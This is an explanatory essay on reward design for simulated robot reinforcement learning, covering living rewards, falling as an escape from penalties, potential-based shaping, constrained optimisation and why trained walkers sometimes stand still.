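Designers can't easily do without the deductions. They typically subtract one amount for the energy the motors use and another for the gap between how the robot moves and how it should move. An untrained robot wastes energy and moves badly, so its reward is negative at almost every step.

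### Falling as a way out

Suppose a simulated walker gets a reward of −1 per step, an episode lasts at most 100 steps and there is no discounting. A walker that falls on step 5 ends the episode with a total of −5, while one that walks for all 100 steps gets −100, unless walking earns extra reward. The table shows the effect of adding a constant to the reward for every step before the episode ends.

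| Constant per step | Falls on step 5 | Falls on step 8 | Walks 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −8 | −100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 50 |

With no constant, the quickest fall gets the best score. A constant above 1 reverses the order.

More generally, suppose the walker averages w per step over a full episode of N steps, and u per step in an episode that ends with a fall on step n. A constant c makes walking the better option when

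c > (nu − Nw)/(N − n)

When u and w are both −1, this gives the 1 in the table. If walking also earns 0.8 per step for forward progress, w rises to −0.2 and the constant only has to exceed about 0.16.

A constant of 0.2 would then make walking better than falling, but a beginner can't walk yet. It falls on step 5 or step 8, which score −4 and −6.4 with this constant. Learning still pushes it toward falling sooner, and it may never discover that walking scores higher. The constant has to exceed 1, the amount the beginner loses per step, for each extra step upright to be worthwhile from the start. So a robot may need a larger living reward while it learns than the best policy requires.

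Penalizing falls instead doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If a robot loses 1 point per step and 100 for falling, it scores −105 by falling on step 5 and −108 by falling on step 8, so a robot that always falls still does better to fall early. Discounting helps a little by making a later penalty smaller, but with γ at 0.99, the penalty must exceed 100 before postponing the fall makes up for the loss of 1 point per step. A living reward above 1 favors the later fall whatever the value of γ.

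However, the constant can't make walking more rewarding than standing. If standing still has no penalty and walking has a penalty of 0.2 per step, the robot gets more reward by standing. To change that, the designer has to give a reward for progress that is larger than the penalty for walking.

Termination bias can also arise when an algorithm learns its reward from demonstrations, but here the designer wrote the deductions and can see how large they are.

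### How robot trainers use it now

In HuMBLE, Zhang and colleagues first train a controller to imitate recordings of human movement. They then train a second controller to copy the first without seeing the recordings, and fine-tune it to follow speed and direction commands. The rewards for imitation and for following commands both include the constant survival reward, alongside terms for accuracy and for smooth, feasible movement.

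An imitation episode ends early if the robot strays too far from the recording. The robot can't collect extra survival reward by stalling, because standing still while the recorded person walks on would soon end the episode, and the robot can't make the recording last longer. In the command-following task, a robot that ignores an order to move can keep the survival reward, but it loses reward for accuracy.

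Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, tested an algorithm meant for rewards that arrive in jumps. They replaced the usual smooth rewards for several standard simulated robots with rewards for reaching milestones, which they set separately for each robot. The one-legged Hopper receives a reward of 5 for each half unit of distance, and the two-legged Walker2d receives 2 for each fifth of a unit.

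An agent early in training that never reaches a milestone would earn no milestone reward, whether it fell on step 5 or step 50. Na and Lee therefore gave Hopper and Walker2d a very small reward for each step to prevent them from collapsing immediately. They kept it small so that most of the learning signal would still come from moving forward.

The four-legged Ant gets no survival reward because it might otherwise learn to stay alive without going anywhere. Ant earns 50 at each of six milestones and loses 10 if the episode ends in a failure such as flipping over. With the new algorithm, it averaged about 272 out of a possible 300. Hopper averaged only about 22, less than it would earn for reaching five of its milestones.

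Ant therefore learned to travel without a survival reward, while Hopper got almost nowhere with one. Ant has four legs and is much harder to tip over than the one-legged Hopper, so the comparison doesn't show that the survival reward failed. It does suggest that how much a robot needs the reward depends on how easily it falls.

### Making the constant depend on the robot's conduct

An ordinary living reward gives a robot the same amount for staying upright even if it moves in a way that would damage its joints. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which violating a constraint shortens the horizon over which the agent counts future reward, even if the episode continues.

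They applied it to simulated human bodies with 18, 22 or 90 muscles. Each body should walk at about 1.09 to 1.32 meters per second and push on the ground with a force of no more than 1.3 times its weight. There are also limits on the strain on its joints and the share of its muscles in use.

At each step, the algorithm adds up how far the body exceeds these limits. It turns the total violation, V, into a continuation probability

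α = e^(−λV)

where λ sets how severely violations count. Milosevic and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million training steps and then held it there. The algorithm multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by α. The body carries on moving in the simulator, but the algorithm values its future as though the episode had ended at that step with probability 1 − α.

With γ at 0.99 and no violations, the agent has a horizon of about 100 steps. If the body stands still, its missing speed counts as a violation of 1. Then α is about 0.82, which lowers the discount factor to about 0.81 and shortens the horizon to about five steps.

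The reward at each step is 1 − f, where f measures muscle effort on a scale from 0 to 1. In a task that never ends, the 1 would be a harmless constant. Here the agent collects less of it when it breaks limits, as we can see by splitting the return into two parts:

(1 − γ) × return = S − (1 − γ) × (total discounted effort while surviving)

S is the probability that the agent is still "surviving" at a randomly chosen step, with earlier steps more likely to be chosen. This term comes from the 1 in the reward. Without the 1, only the effort term would remain, and the agent could reduce it by breaking limits and shortening its horizon.

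If walking takes an effort of 0.2 per step, standing still takes none, and γ is 0.99, the returns are as follows.

| What the body does | Reward −f, with limits | Reward 1 − f, no limits | Reward 1 − f, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks within the limits | −20 | 80 | 80 |
| Stands still | 0 | 100 | 4.3 |

Walking is the better option only when both the constant and the limits are in place. The constant makes a long future valuable, and a body that doesn't walk loses most of that future because of the limits. Milosevic and colleagues note that not walking becomes the best policy without the limits, so they didn't use that version as a comparison.

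They also tried the method on Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard test tasks in which rewards can be negative. The method assumes that rewards are never below zero, because shrinking a negative reward would make a violation look attractive. So they first added a fixed positive constant to the rewards.

On the body with 90 muscles, the resulting walk matched human movement about 63% of the time at its best, compared with 65% for an earlier method by Schumacher and colleagues that adjusts the penalty for effort during training. Training was steadier with the new method. But Milosevic and colleagues searched extensively for suitable limits beforehand. Their method also only discourages violations and can't guarantee that the agent avoids them.

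In the earlier method, the reward for speed also acts as a living reward, which is easy to overlook. It equals e^(−(v − v*)²) when the speed v is below the target v*. This is always positive, so it doesn't encourage early falls. But with a target of 1.2 meters per second, a body that stands still gets about 0.24 per step from this term. Whether standing still is worthwhile then depends on the deductions for effort and strain.

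### Does more weight on survival help?

A designer can strengthen the incentive to survive by adding another constant η to the reward, which multiplies S by 1 + η. Milosevic and colleagues left η at zero for the walking bodies. To check whether this gave survival too little weight, they also trained an agent on survival alone.

They compared two otherwise identical agents on the body with 22 muscles. One chose its actions to maximize the usual reward, 1 − f. The other ignored effort, so its reward was 1 before the adjustment for violations. Each agent had three training runs, and the results below are averages over the last 5 million steps.

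| | Usual reward | Survival alone |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated survival probability | 0.691 ± 0.007 | 0.683 ± 0.014 |
| Task reward | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Violation per step | 0.082 | 0.111 |
| Episode length in steps | 922 | 935 |

Training an agent on survival alone did not improve its survival. The difference of 0.008 between the two agents is smaller than the variation between runs, so they survived about equally well. The agent trained on survival alone also used more effort and exceeded the limits by more.

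Milosevic and colleagues conclude that the 1 in the usual reward already puts substantial pressure on the agent to survive. They limit this conclusion to one body and one training procedure, and they don't claim that either agent reached the highest possible survival. With perfect training, the agent that optimized only survival would have survived at least as well as the other. The near-tie may mean that there was little room to improve survival, or that training left both agents short of the best they could do.

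The probability of 0.69 comes from the formula for α, under which a body can lose "survival" by walking too slowly without ever falling, so it isn't the chance of staying upright. Both agents also received the constant 1. The test therefore shows that extra emphasis on survival brought no benefit here, but not how well the body would have learned without the constant.

### When staying is the task

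Some tasks consist of staying in a particular state, so a reward for staying there is a reward for doing the task. In Na and Lee's version of a balancing task with two connected poles, the agent gets 20 per step when both poles are almost upright, less when they lean further and nothing when they lean too far. It also gets a bonus of 500 at step 500 and another at step 1,000. The reward per step is a region bonus, so it favors a steady balance over a wobbling one.

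Staying alive can also be the whole task, as in *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016), where an agent has to survive a fixed number of steps. Its probability of surviving them all is the product of its chances of surviving each step. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so Yoshida uses the logarithm of the chance of surviving the next step as the reward.

This reward is never positive, since the logarithm of a probability is at most 0. It still doesn't encourage the agent to die early, because the sum always covers the full number of steps. In Yoshida's example, an agent on a small grid has a battery that works best at level 60. The reward from the battery is 0 at that level and −0.4 at level 40. Eating the wrong object halves the chance of survival, which lowers the reward by another 0.69.

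A living reward can lead to a different choice than Yoshida's objective, because maximizing it means maximizing the expected number of steps alive. Suppose one plan gives the agent an even chance of dying at once or surviving all 100 steps, while another always keeps it alive for exactly 60. With a living reward of 1 per step, the second plan is better, since it earns 60 and the first earns about 50 on average. The first plan is better under Yoshida's objective, because the second never gets the agent to step 100.

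Rewarding a robot only for arrival causes trouble when it should also stay at its target. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that gives an agent −1 for every step until it first reaches its target. The name comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that estimates how long an event takes to happen. Here the event is arrival, so the agent "survives" until it arrives, and the method contains no living reward.

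Because only the first arrival counts, the agent gains nothing by slowing down. With γ at 0.99, a reckless lunge that arrives after 50 steps incurs a total discounted penalty of about 39, while a controlled approach that takes 80 steps incurs about 55. The simulated humanoid learned to throw itself at the target and fall. In the best case, it reached the target in every episode but spent almost no time there. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a target hit it so hard that the cube slid past.

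Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues changed the definition of arrival so that the agent has to stay at the target for k steps in a row. A lunge that ends in a fall no longer counts as arriving, and its penalty rises to 100 if the humanoid never gets up, while the penalty for a controlled approach stays at 55. With k set to 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps at the target.

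The arm needed a lower k than the humanoid to stay at the target. A separate test estimated how likely each robot was to be away from the target after meeting the requirement. With k at 1, this probability was close to 1 for both robots. Raising k to 4 reduced it to about 0.3 for the arm but hardly changed it for the humanoid. Even with k at 32, the humanoid's probability was still about 0.43. A cube usually stays where the arm leaves it, while a humanoid has to keep its balance at every step.

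## The view that safety should be rewarded in another form

A robot that earns a bonus for every step in a safe place earns more the longer it stays there. Some researchers therefore prefer to reward it for moving somewhere safer, which it can't keep doing without also moving back. Others take safety out of the reward and set a limit on how much danger the robot may run into.

### The bicycle and the ball

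In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, according to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

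Murphy describes a similar problem in robot soccer. An agent that earns a reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it and let it go repeatedly instead of trying to win. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives a hypothetical version of the bicycle task that is closer to a living reward, in which the agent gets a bonus for staying balanced. If turning toward the goal risks a fall, the agent's best policy may be to ride in circles.

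Klassen uses a small example to explain the circling. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. One move forward and one move back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat the pair forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move back, the pair earns −2, as it did before either change.

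Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this balance into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which might be high near the goal or in safe places. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that it never changes which policies are best, however badly the designer chooses the potentials. They also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds even if the potentials change during training.

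### Why the terms cancel

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they drop out. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the total for an episode of N steps:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

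The route between the two states makes no difference. Without discounting, a loop adds no reward because it returns the agent to the potential it started from. With discounting, a single loop may produce a small gain or loss, but looping forever gives no advantage, because γᴺ shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), the same as for any other endless run.

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), but it may influence where the episode ends and how long it lasts, so the designer has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Grześ shows what can happen otherwise with an agent choosing between two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, the agent gets 1,000γ for the worse ending and 100 + 10γ for the better one, so it should choose the worse ending whenever γ is above about 0.1.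 If both endings have a potential of zero, it gets 0 for the worse one and 100 for the better one, so it should choose the better one.

Even when there is only one way to finish, a positive potential at the end gives a discounting agent an extra reason to finish early, and a negative one gives it a reason to delay.

Training episodes that stop at a time limit need the same correction. Grześ recommends using a potential of zero for whichever state the episode stops in, even if that state has its usual potential in other episodes. An algorithm that bootstraps at the cut-off doesn't need this correction. Shaping lowers the value of each state by exactly Φ(s), and the algorithm's estimate for the last state already includes that reduction.

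### What the agent gets for staying put

If the agent stays where it is, s′ is the same as s and the shaping reward is

F = −(1 − γ)Φ(s)

With γ at 0.99, an agent loses 0.1 for each step it stays in a state with a potential of 10. If the potential is −10, it gains 0.1 per step, which looks just like a living reward. The table compares the two for an agent that could finish its task in one step, leaving out the reward for the task itself.

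| What the agent does | Living reward of 0.1 | Shaping with a potential of −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes at once | 0 | 10 |
| Waits 100 steps, then finishes | 6.3 | 10 |
| Never finishes | 10 | 10 |

The difference comes from the last step. When the agent finishes, its potential rises from −10 to 0 and it receives a reward of 10. Waiting delays that reward, and the 0.1 per step exactly offsets the loss from the delay.

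Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state, except where the agent enters a terminal state. They point out that earlier work by Sun and colleagues on constant rewards left out this exception, which matters in tasks that end.

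Potential-based shaping therefore removes the incentive to stall, but it can't make the best policy safer. Suppose the robot with the box loses nothing by toppling, and the designer gives the dock a potential of 5 and the step in the floor a potential of 0. Without discounting, the shaping rewards total −5 whether the robot shelves the box or falls over. The shaping rewards may steer the robot away from the step early in training, but once fully trained it should take the same risks as before. Müller and Kudenko similarly argue that the incentive to end at the goal has to come from the original reward.

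### Shaping can still slow learning

Murphy notes that when an agent stores a separate value for every state, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as its initial value estimates. Good potentials can therefore speed up learning, but bad ones can mislead the agent for a long time, and it may stall even though stalling isn't the best policy.

Müller and Kudenko saw this on a square grid where the agent gets −1 per step until it reaches the far corner, with a limit of 250 steps per episode. They based the potentials on the distance to the goal and then shifted them all by b/(γ − 1), which adds b to every reward except the one for ending the episode. When the initial value estimates were zero, b should in theory have been 1, to cancel the −1 per step.

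With this shift, some runs learned very quickly, but others did not learn the task within the 250,000 training steps. With γ at 0.95, the shift lowers every potential by 20, so the agent gets a shaping reward of about 20 when an episode ends, including, in this experiment, when it reaches the time limit. Some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time instead of looking for the goal. Müller and Kudenko expect that these agents would have found the goal with enough training.

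In a pole-balancing task that already gave the agent 1 per step, a positive b kept its scores close to zero, while a zero or negative b helped it learn faster than without shaping. A likely reason is that with b at 1 and γ at 0.99, the agent gets about 100 as soon as the pole tips too far. In theory the rewards balance out, but an agent early in training hasn't yet learned how much it could earn by keeping the pole up.

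Negative potentials caused a different problem in *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022). The agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. It received a penalty of 1 per step, plus shaping with potentials that rose toward zero with each flag. It therefore earned extra reward for each step without progress, and it learned orders of magnitude more slowly than with the penalty alone. Its initial value estimates were zero, so untried actions didn't look better than the ones it already knew, and it explored without direction.

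### A running humanoid

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested whether potential-based shaping helps on a more complicated system, a simulated MIT Humanoid trained to run and turn on command. The basic reward covered speed, turning and smooth movement, with a penalty of 100 for falls and other failures.

Jeon and colleagues compared this basic reward with two versions that also encouraged good posture. In one, the robot received a direct bonus at each step for holding its torso upright, staying near a height of 0.6 meters and keeping its legs symmetrical. This region bonus was large. The robot could earn up to 11 per step for posture, compared with up to 15 for following the speed and turning commands. The other version used the same posture scores as potentials, so the robot gained reward only when its posture improved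 and lost reward when it got worse.

Jeon and colleagues trained each version ten times, and all three reached similar running performance within 1,000 rounds of training. The robots with potential-based rewards learned slightly faster, though the team calls this gain marginal, and they scored slightly higher on the basic reward. Their results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for the direct bonus and 2.0 for the basic reward alone.

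The larger benefit appeared when they varied the weight of each posture reward from a tenth to ten times its normal value. The potential-based versions performed well over a much wider range of weights than the direct bonuses did. With a heavily weighted direct bonus, the robot held the rewarded posture instead of running well. Rewarding an upright torso was especially harmful, since a running robot needs to lean and sway.

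However, Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the exact formula, so they left out the γ and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s). We can rewrite this as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is exact shaping. The rest is a region bonus equal to (1 − γ) times the posture score, or 1% of the score at their γ of 0.99. The robot therefore still had a very weak incentive to hold the rewarded posture. This may be acceptable in exchange for stable training, but multiplying the potentials by 100 would bring back the full bonus.

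### Limiting danger instead of pricing it

Since shaping can't make the best policy safer, the designer still has to make safety part of the task. One way is to penalize accidents, but it is easy to make the penalty too small. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the example of a car that earns 10 for completing a trip, −50 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. A plan that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the car should drive rather than stay parked, even though most people would consider that crash rate reckless.

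Knox and his coauthors checked nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven of them gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that never left its parking spot. These seven put too little weight on safety, which is the opposite of the error that makes agents idle.

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses a limit instead of a price. The agent has to

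maximize E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E means the expected value, G is the return from the task, C is the total cost (such as the number of falls) and d is the limit. Once the agent is within the limit, it gains nothing from being safer still. With a region bonus, by contrast, it would gain from every extra step in the safe area.

Suppose a warehouse robot can work fast, work carefully or rest for a whole shift. Working fast shelves 10 boxes on average, with a 20% chance of a fall. Working carefully shelves 6, with a 5% chance. Resting shelves none and has no risk. The best plan depends on the limit set on the chance of a fall.

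| Limit on the chance of a fall per shift | Best plan | Average boxes per shift | Equivalent price of a fall, in boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Always work fast | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | Work fast in a third of shifts, carefully in the rest | 7.3 | 27 |
| 5% | Always work carefully | 6 | 27 to 120 |
| 1% | Work carefully in a fifth of shifts, rest in the others | 1.2 | 120 |
| 0 | Always rest | 0 | 120 or more |

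The last column shows how the limit turns back into a price. A common method, named after the mathematician Lagrange, replaces the constrained problem with a single quantity:

E[G] − λ(E[C] − d)

The number λ, called a multiplier, sets the penalty for each unit of cost. The agent learns to maximize its reward minus λ times the cost, while the algorithm raises λ if the agent exceeds the cost limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the agent is well within the limit. The designer doesn't have to guess that a fall should cancel out the reward for 27 boxes, but the agent still learns from a reward that includes a penalty for falling.

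A tight limit can therefore make idling the best policy even without a bonus for safety. At 1%, the robot rests in four shifts out of five, because even careful work is too risky to do every shift. The limit applies only to the average risk, so the robot meets it even though its risk is 5% in each shift it works. If the designer also demands at least three boxes per shift, no plan satisfies both requirements. The designer then has to accept more falls or less work, or build a robot that falls less often.

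### A robot with nothing but constraints

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and removed the task reward altogether. They trained Tachyon 3, a Sony robot with six telescopic legs on wheels, to stand up from a random pose. The robot had to satisfy five kinds of constraint:

- Every leg must be within 0.001 radians and 1 millimeter of its target position at the last step.
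- The robot must not fall over.
- Its body must not touch the floor.
- Its hip joints must not turn faster than 2 radians per second.
- Its body must be level at the last step.

Standing up is itself a constraint, so lying still isn't a safe option. A robot that stays down misses its target position, and the multiplier for that constraint rises until standing up becomes worthwhile. During training, the multiplier for falling settled early because the robot soon learned not to fall. The multipliers for the final pose, body contact and leg speed kept growing, which suggests these constraints were harder to meet.

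Ishihara and colleagues compared their method with five hand-written rewards. To keep the comparison fair, they used only the constraints on the final pose and on falling. The robot reached the target pose with these constraints, but not with any of the five rewards. The best of the five mostly rewarded improvements in the robot's pose from one step to the next, much like potential-based shaping without the discount factor γ. Ishihara and colleagues claim only that a working reward is difficult to find, not that none exists.

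They then tested a policy trained with all five kinds of constraint on the real robot, without further training. It stood up from all 19 starting poses, nine of which were harder than those in the simulation tests. In simulation, it didn't meet every constraint perfectly, and the body still touched the floor about 0.6% of the time.

These constraints don't encourage the robot to stand up early. It can observe the time, so it could lie still and stand up just before the last step without penalty. That doesn't matter if only the final pose counts, but a designer who wants the task done quickly would need another constraint or a reward for speed. Ishihara and colleagues suggest combining constraints with rewards for tasks such as walking as fast as possible, where a fixed target wouldn't work.

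A constraint can also bring back a living reward by accident. One of Ishihara and colleagues' general formulas allows an unsafe event on a share p of the steps. The algorithm scores each safe step p and each unsafe step p − 1, then multiplies the score by λ. With p at 0.01 and λ at 50, the agent earns 0.5 for every safe step, which favors delay if finishing the task ends the episode. The problem didn't arise for the limits on body contact and leg speed on Tachyon 3, because they set p to zero for both.

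### Making bad endings worse than waiting

Zhou and colleagues keep safety in the reward but restrict the numbers a designer may choose. In the simplest version of Tiered Reward, they divide states into goals, obstacles and background states. Goals and obstacles both end the task. The rewards have to satisfy

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the return from wandering among background states forever. The right-hand side of the condition is the stalling threshold again, and the left-hand side removes the agent's incentive to fail in order to escape penalties.

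Under this condition, reaching a goal one step later always lowers the return, and hitting an obstacle one step later always raises it. Zhou and colleagues use this to prove that the best policy is Pareto-optimal, which means that if another policy is more likely to have reached a goal by some point in time, or less likely to have hit an obstacle, it must do worse on one of these two measures at some point.

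Ranking the three rewards in the right order isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues tried 1,000 random sets of rewards on the grid with two exits, always giving the good exit the highest reward and the bad exit the lowest. In 90.5% of cases, the resulting policy was worse than some other policy by this standard. In one example, the reward was −1 for the bad exit, −0.9 for an ordinary square and 0 for the good exit. With γ at 0.9, wandering forever returns −9, so the agent had little reason to avoid the bad exit.

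The method also works with more than three levels, such as one for each flag the agent has collected. All rewards are zero or negative, and the penalty at each level must be more than 1/(1 − γ) times the penalty at the level above. On the flag grid, the agent learned faster with these rewards than with a penalty of 1 per step. But with γ at 0.99, the penalties grow at least a hundredfold with each level down. When Zhou and colleagues scaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 0 for a neural network, the better levels became almost indistinguishable. In a task with four connected rooms, using more than five levels slowed learning, even though they had lowered γ to 0.5 to keep the numbers manageable.

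The guarantee also allows an agent to do nothing when every useful action is risky. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, hitting an obstacle earns −1,000 and waiting earns 0. These rewards satisfy the condition. If every route to the goal has a 1% chance of hitting an obstacle, heading for the goal has an expected return of about −9 before discounting, so the agent should wait forever. Waiting is Pareto-optimal here because any policy that sometimes reaches the goal also sometimes hits an obstacle.

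## Is standing still the best policy or only where learning stops?

When a robot stands still instead of walking, we can look for a policy that earns more under the same reward. If there is one, standing still isn't the best policy, and learning stopped too early. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) give the clearest example in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, although they were mainly studying how simple an algorithm could be and still train the standard simulated robots to walk.

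Their policies contain no neural network. Each policy is a grid of weights that converts the robot's measurements, such as its joint angles and speeds, directly into motor commands. To improve the weights, the algorithm picks a random change δ and runs two episodes, one that adds δ to the weights and one that subtracts it. After doing this for many random changes, it moves the weights by

(α / bσ) × Σ (r₊ − r₋)δ

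Here r₊ and r₋ are the total rewards of the two episodes, α sets the size of the move, b is the number of changes in the sum and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If adding δ gave a higher total reward than subtracting it, the weights move in the direction of δ.

### A humanoid that earns 5,000 by standing

Mania and colleagues used version 0.9.3 of OpenAI Gym, in which Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid all get a survival bonus at each step until they fall. The humanoid's bonus is 5, so if it stands still for 1,000 steps, it earns 5,000 minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. If it then falls forward at the end, it earns slightly more than 5,000.

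With the bonus in place, the algorithm found policies that made the robots stand still for all 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues thought these were probably local optima, where learning had got stuck, so they subtracted the bonus during training but kept it when they scored the trained policies.

The best humanoid policy then averaged about 11,600 points. The bonus could account for at most 5,000 of these, so the humanoid earned at least 6,600 by moving. Standing still earned less than half of the best policy's total under the same reward, so it wasn't the best policy. Discounting doesn't affect this comparison, because this algorithm maximizes the undiscounted total for the episode, which is also what the scores measure.

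Mania and colleagues don't say how often their algorithm got stuck when the bonus was in place, so we know the trap exists but not how hard it is to avoid. Removing the bonus didn't get rid of every local optimum. When they trained the humanoid with 100 random seeds, some policies hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

The bonus also makes published scores harder to interpret. Researchers often compare algorithms by how many episodes each needs to reach a set score. For the humanoid, Gu and colleagues used a score of 2,500, and Rajeswaran and colleagues used 5,280. A humanoid that stands still passes 2,500 halfway through the episode and finishes about 280 points short of 5,280. Mania and colleagues rejected both scores as evidence of walking and used 6,000 instead, which a humanoid can reach only by earning at least 1,000 points from movement.

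### A beginner loses too much by falling

Walking can be hard to learn even when it earns more than twice as much as standing, because a robot falls often while learning. Suppose a beginner earns 2 points per step for moving forward and falls after 100 steps. The table compares its total reward with that of a robot that stands still and one that walks as well as the best humanoid.

| What the robot does | No bonus | Bonus of 5 per step |
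|---|---|---|
| Stands for 1,000 steps | 0 | 5,000 |
| Lurches forward and falls after 100 steps | 200 | 700 |
| Walks for 1,000 steps | 6,600 | 11,600 |

Walking scores highest in both columns. Without the bonus, lurching scores higher than standing, so the algorithm can move from standing to lurching to walking. With the bonus, a robot that starts to lurch loses 4,300 points.

In general, a robot that earns v per step from moving and c per step from the bonus has to stay up for more than

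cN/(c + v)

steps to beat one that stands for all N steps. For the lurching robot, this is about 714 steps with a bonus of 5 and about 333 with a bonus of 1. Until it can last that long, learning pushes it back toward standing.

Small changes to a policy can easily cause a fall. Mania and colleagues noticed that once the humanoid was earning high rewards, random changes to the policy's weights could make it fall early, so total rewards varied widely between episodes.

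Mania and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it, that the designers of OpenAI Gym probably added the bonus for staying up to help algorithms that train policies with random actions. Such a policy might set a hip motor's force to 0.3, give or take 0.2, so the robot keeps twitching even if its average command would hold it still. The bonus rewards the robot for keeping its balance, and the twitching still leads it to try new movements. The policies in Mania and colleagues' experiments always give the same command in the same state, so a robot that finds a stable pose can hold it for the whole episode.

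### The first action that earns a bonus looks best

A bonus can also discourage exploration through the agent's value estimates. Many algorithms start their estimates of each action's value near zero and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. A positive reward for standing raises the estimate for standing but not for actions the agent hasn't tried, so the agent usually keeps standing.

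Suppose an agent has only ever stood still, and γ is 0.99. The table shows how the agent compares standing still with a step it has never tried.

| Reward per step for standing | Estimated value of standing | Estimated value of the untried step | Action that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | Standing |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| −1 | −100 | 0 | The untried step |

In the first row, the agent keeps standing even if the step would lead to a return of 150. It won't try the step unless the algorithm sometimes makes it act at random.

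Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, describe adding a constant b to every reward as a change in the agent's starting estimates. The constant raises all the true values by b/(1 − γ), so an agent whose estimates still start at zero learns as it would have learned the original task with estimates that started at −b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a constant of 1 is like starting every estimate at −100, which makes untried actions look bad, while a constant of −1 is like starting at 100, which makes them look good.

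Sun and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a grid where the agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward of 1 only when it reaches the bottom right corner. Subtracting a constant from the reward helped Q-learning find the goal much faster. It also worked better than a count-based method, which rewards the agent for visiting places it has rarely been. They point out that novelty bonuses arrive only after the agent has tried something new, while high starting estimates make an action attractive before the agent has tried it.

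Adding a positive constant to the reward can help when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try unfamiliar actions. Low estimates for those actions then keep the agent close to the recorded behavior. Sun and colleagues report better results with a positive constant in this setting.

Müller and Kudenko noted that this argument leaves out tasks that end, so it doesn't fully describe a living reward. A robot that falls loses its later bonuses whatever its starting estimates were. The effect is also less clear-cut in a neural network, where learning that one action is good tends to raise the estimates for similar actions.

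Mania and colleagues' algorithm has no value estimates and only compares the total rewards of whole episodes. Low starting estimates therefore can't explain why their robots stood still, but the reward lost by falling can. In algorithms that do estimate values, both may cause stalling, and raising the starting estimates would remove only the first cause.

Trying an unfamiliar action once is not enough for an agent to learn to walk. *NeurIPS Learn to Move Competition* (2019), a contestant's account of training a simulated human body, estimates that one full walking cycle took about 25 consecutive decisions. A single random action is more likely to make the agent stumble than to show it how much reward walking earns.

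### Bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

*Learning to Locomote* tested bonuses of different sizes on a simulated two-legged walker that moves in two dimensions. The walker was trained with TD3, an algorithm that estimates values with neural networks. The researchers did ten training runs for each bonus, using the same ten random seeds. They left the bonus out when they scored the trained policies so that the comparison would be fair.

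| Survival bonus per step | What the walker learned |
|---|---|
| 0 | To fall forward |
| 1, the default | To walk, with by far the highest score |
| 5 | To balance without ever stepping forward |

*Learning to Locomote* describes standing still as a local minimum, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Raising the bonus from 1 to 5 makes standing more attractive compared with a risky walk, so standing still might have become the best policy. The scores also leave out the bonus, so they don't show which behavior earned more under the reward the agent was trained to maximize.

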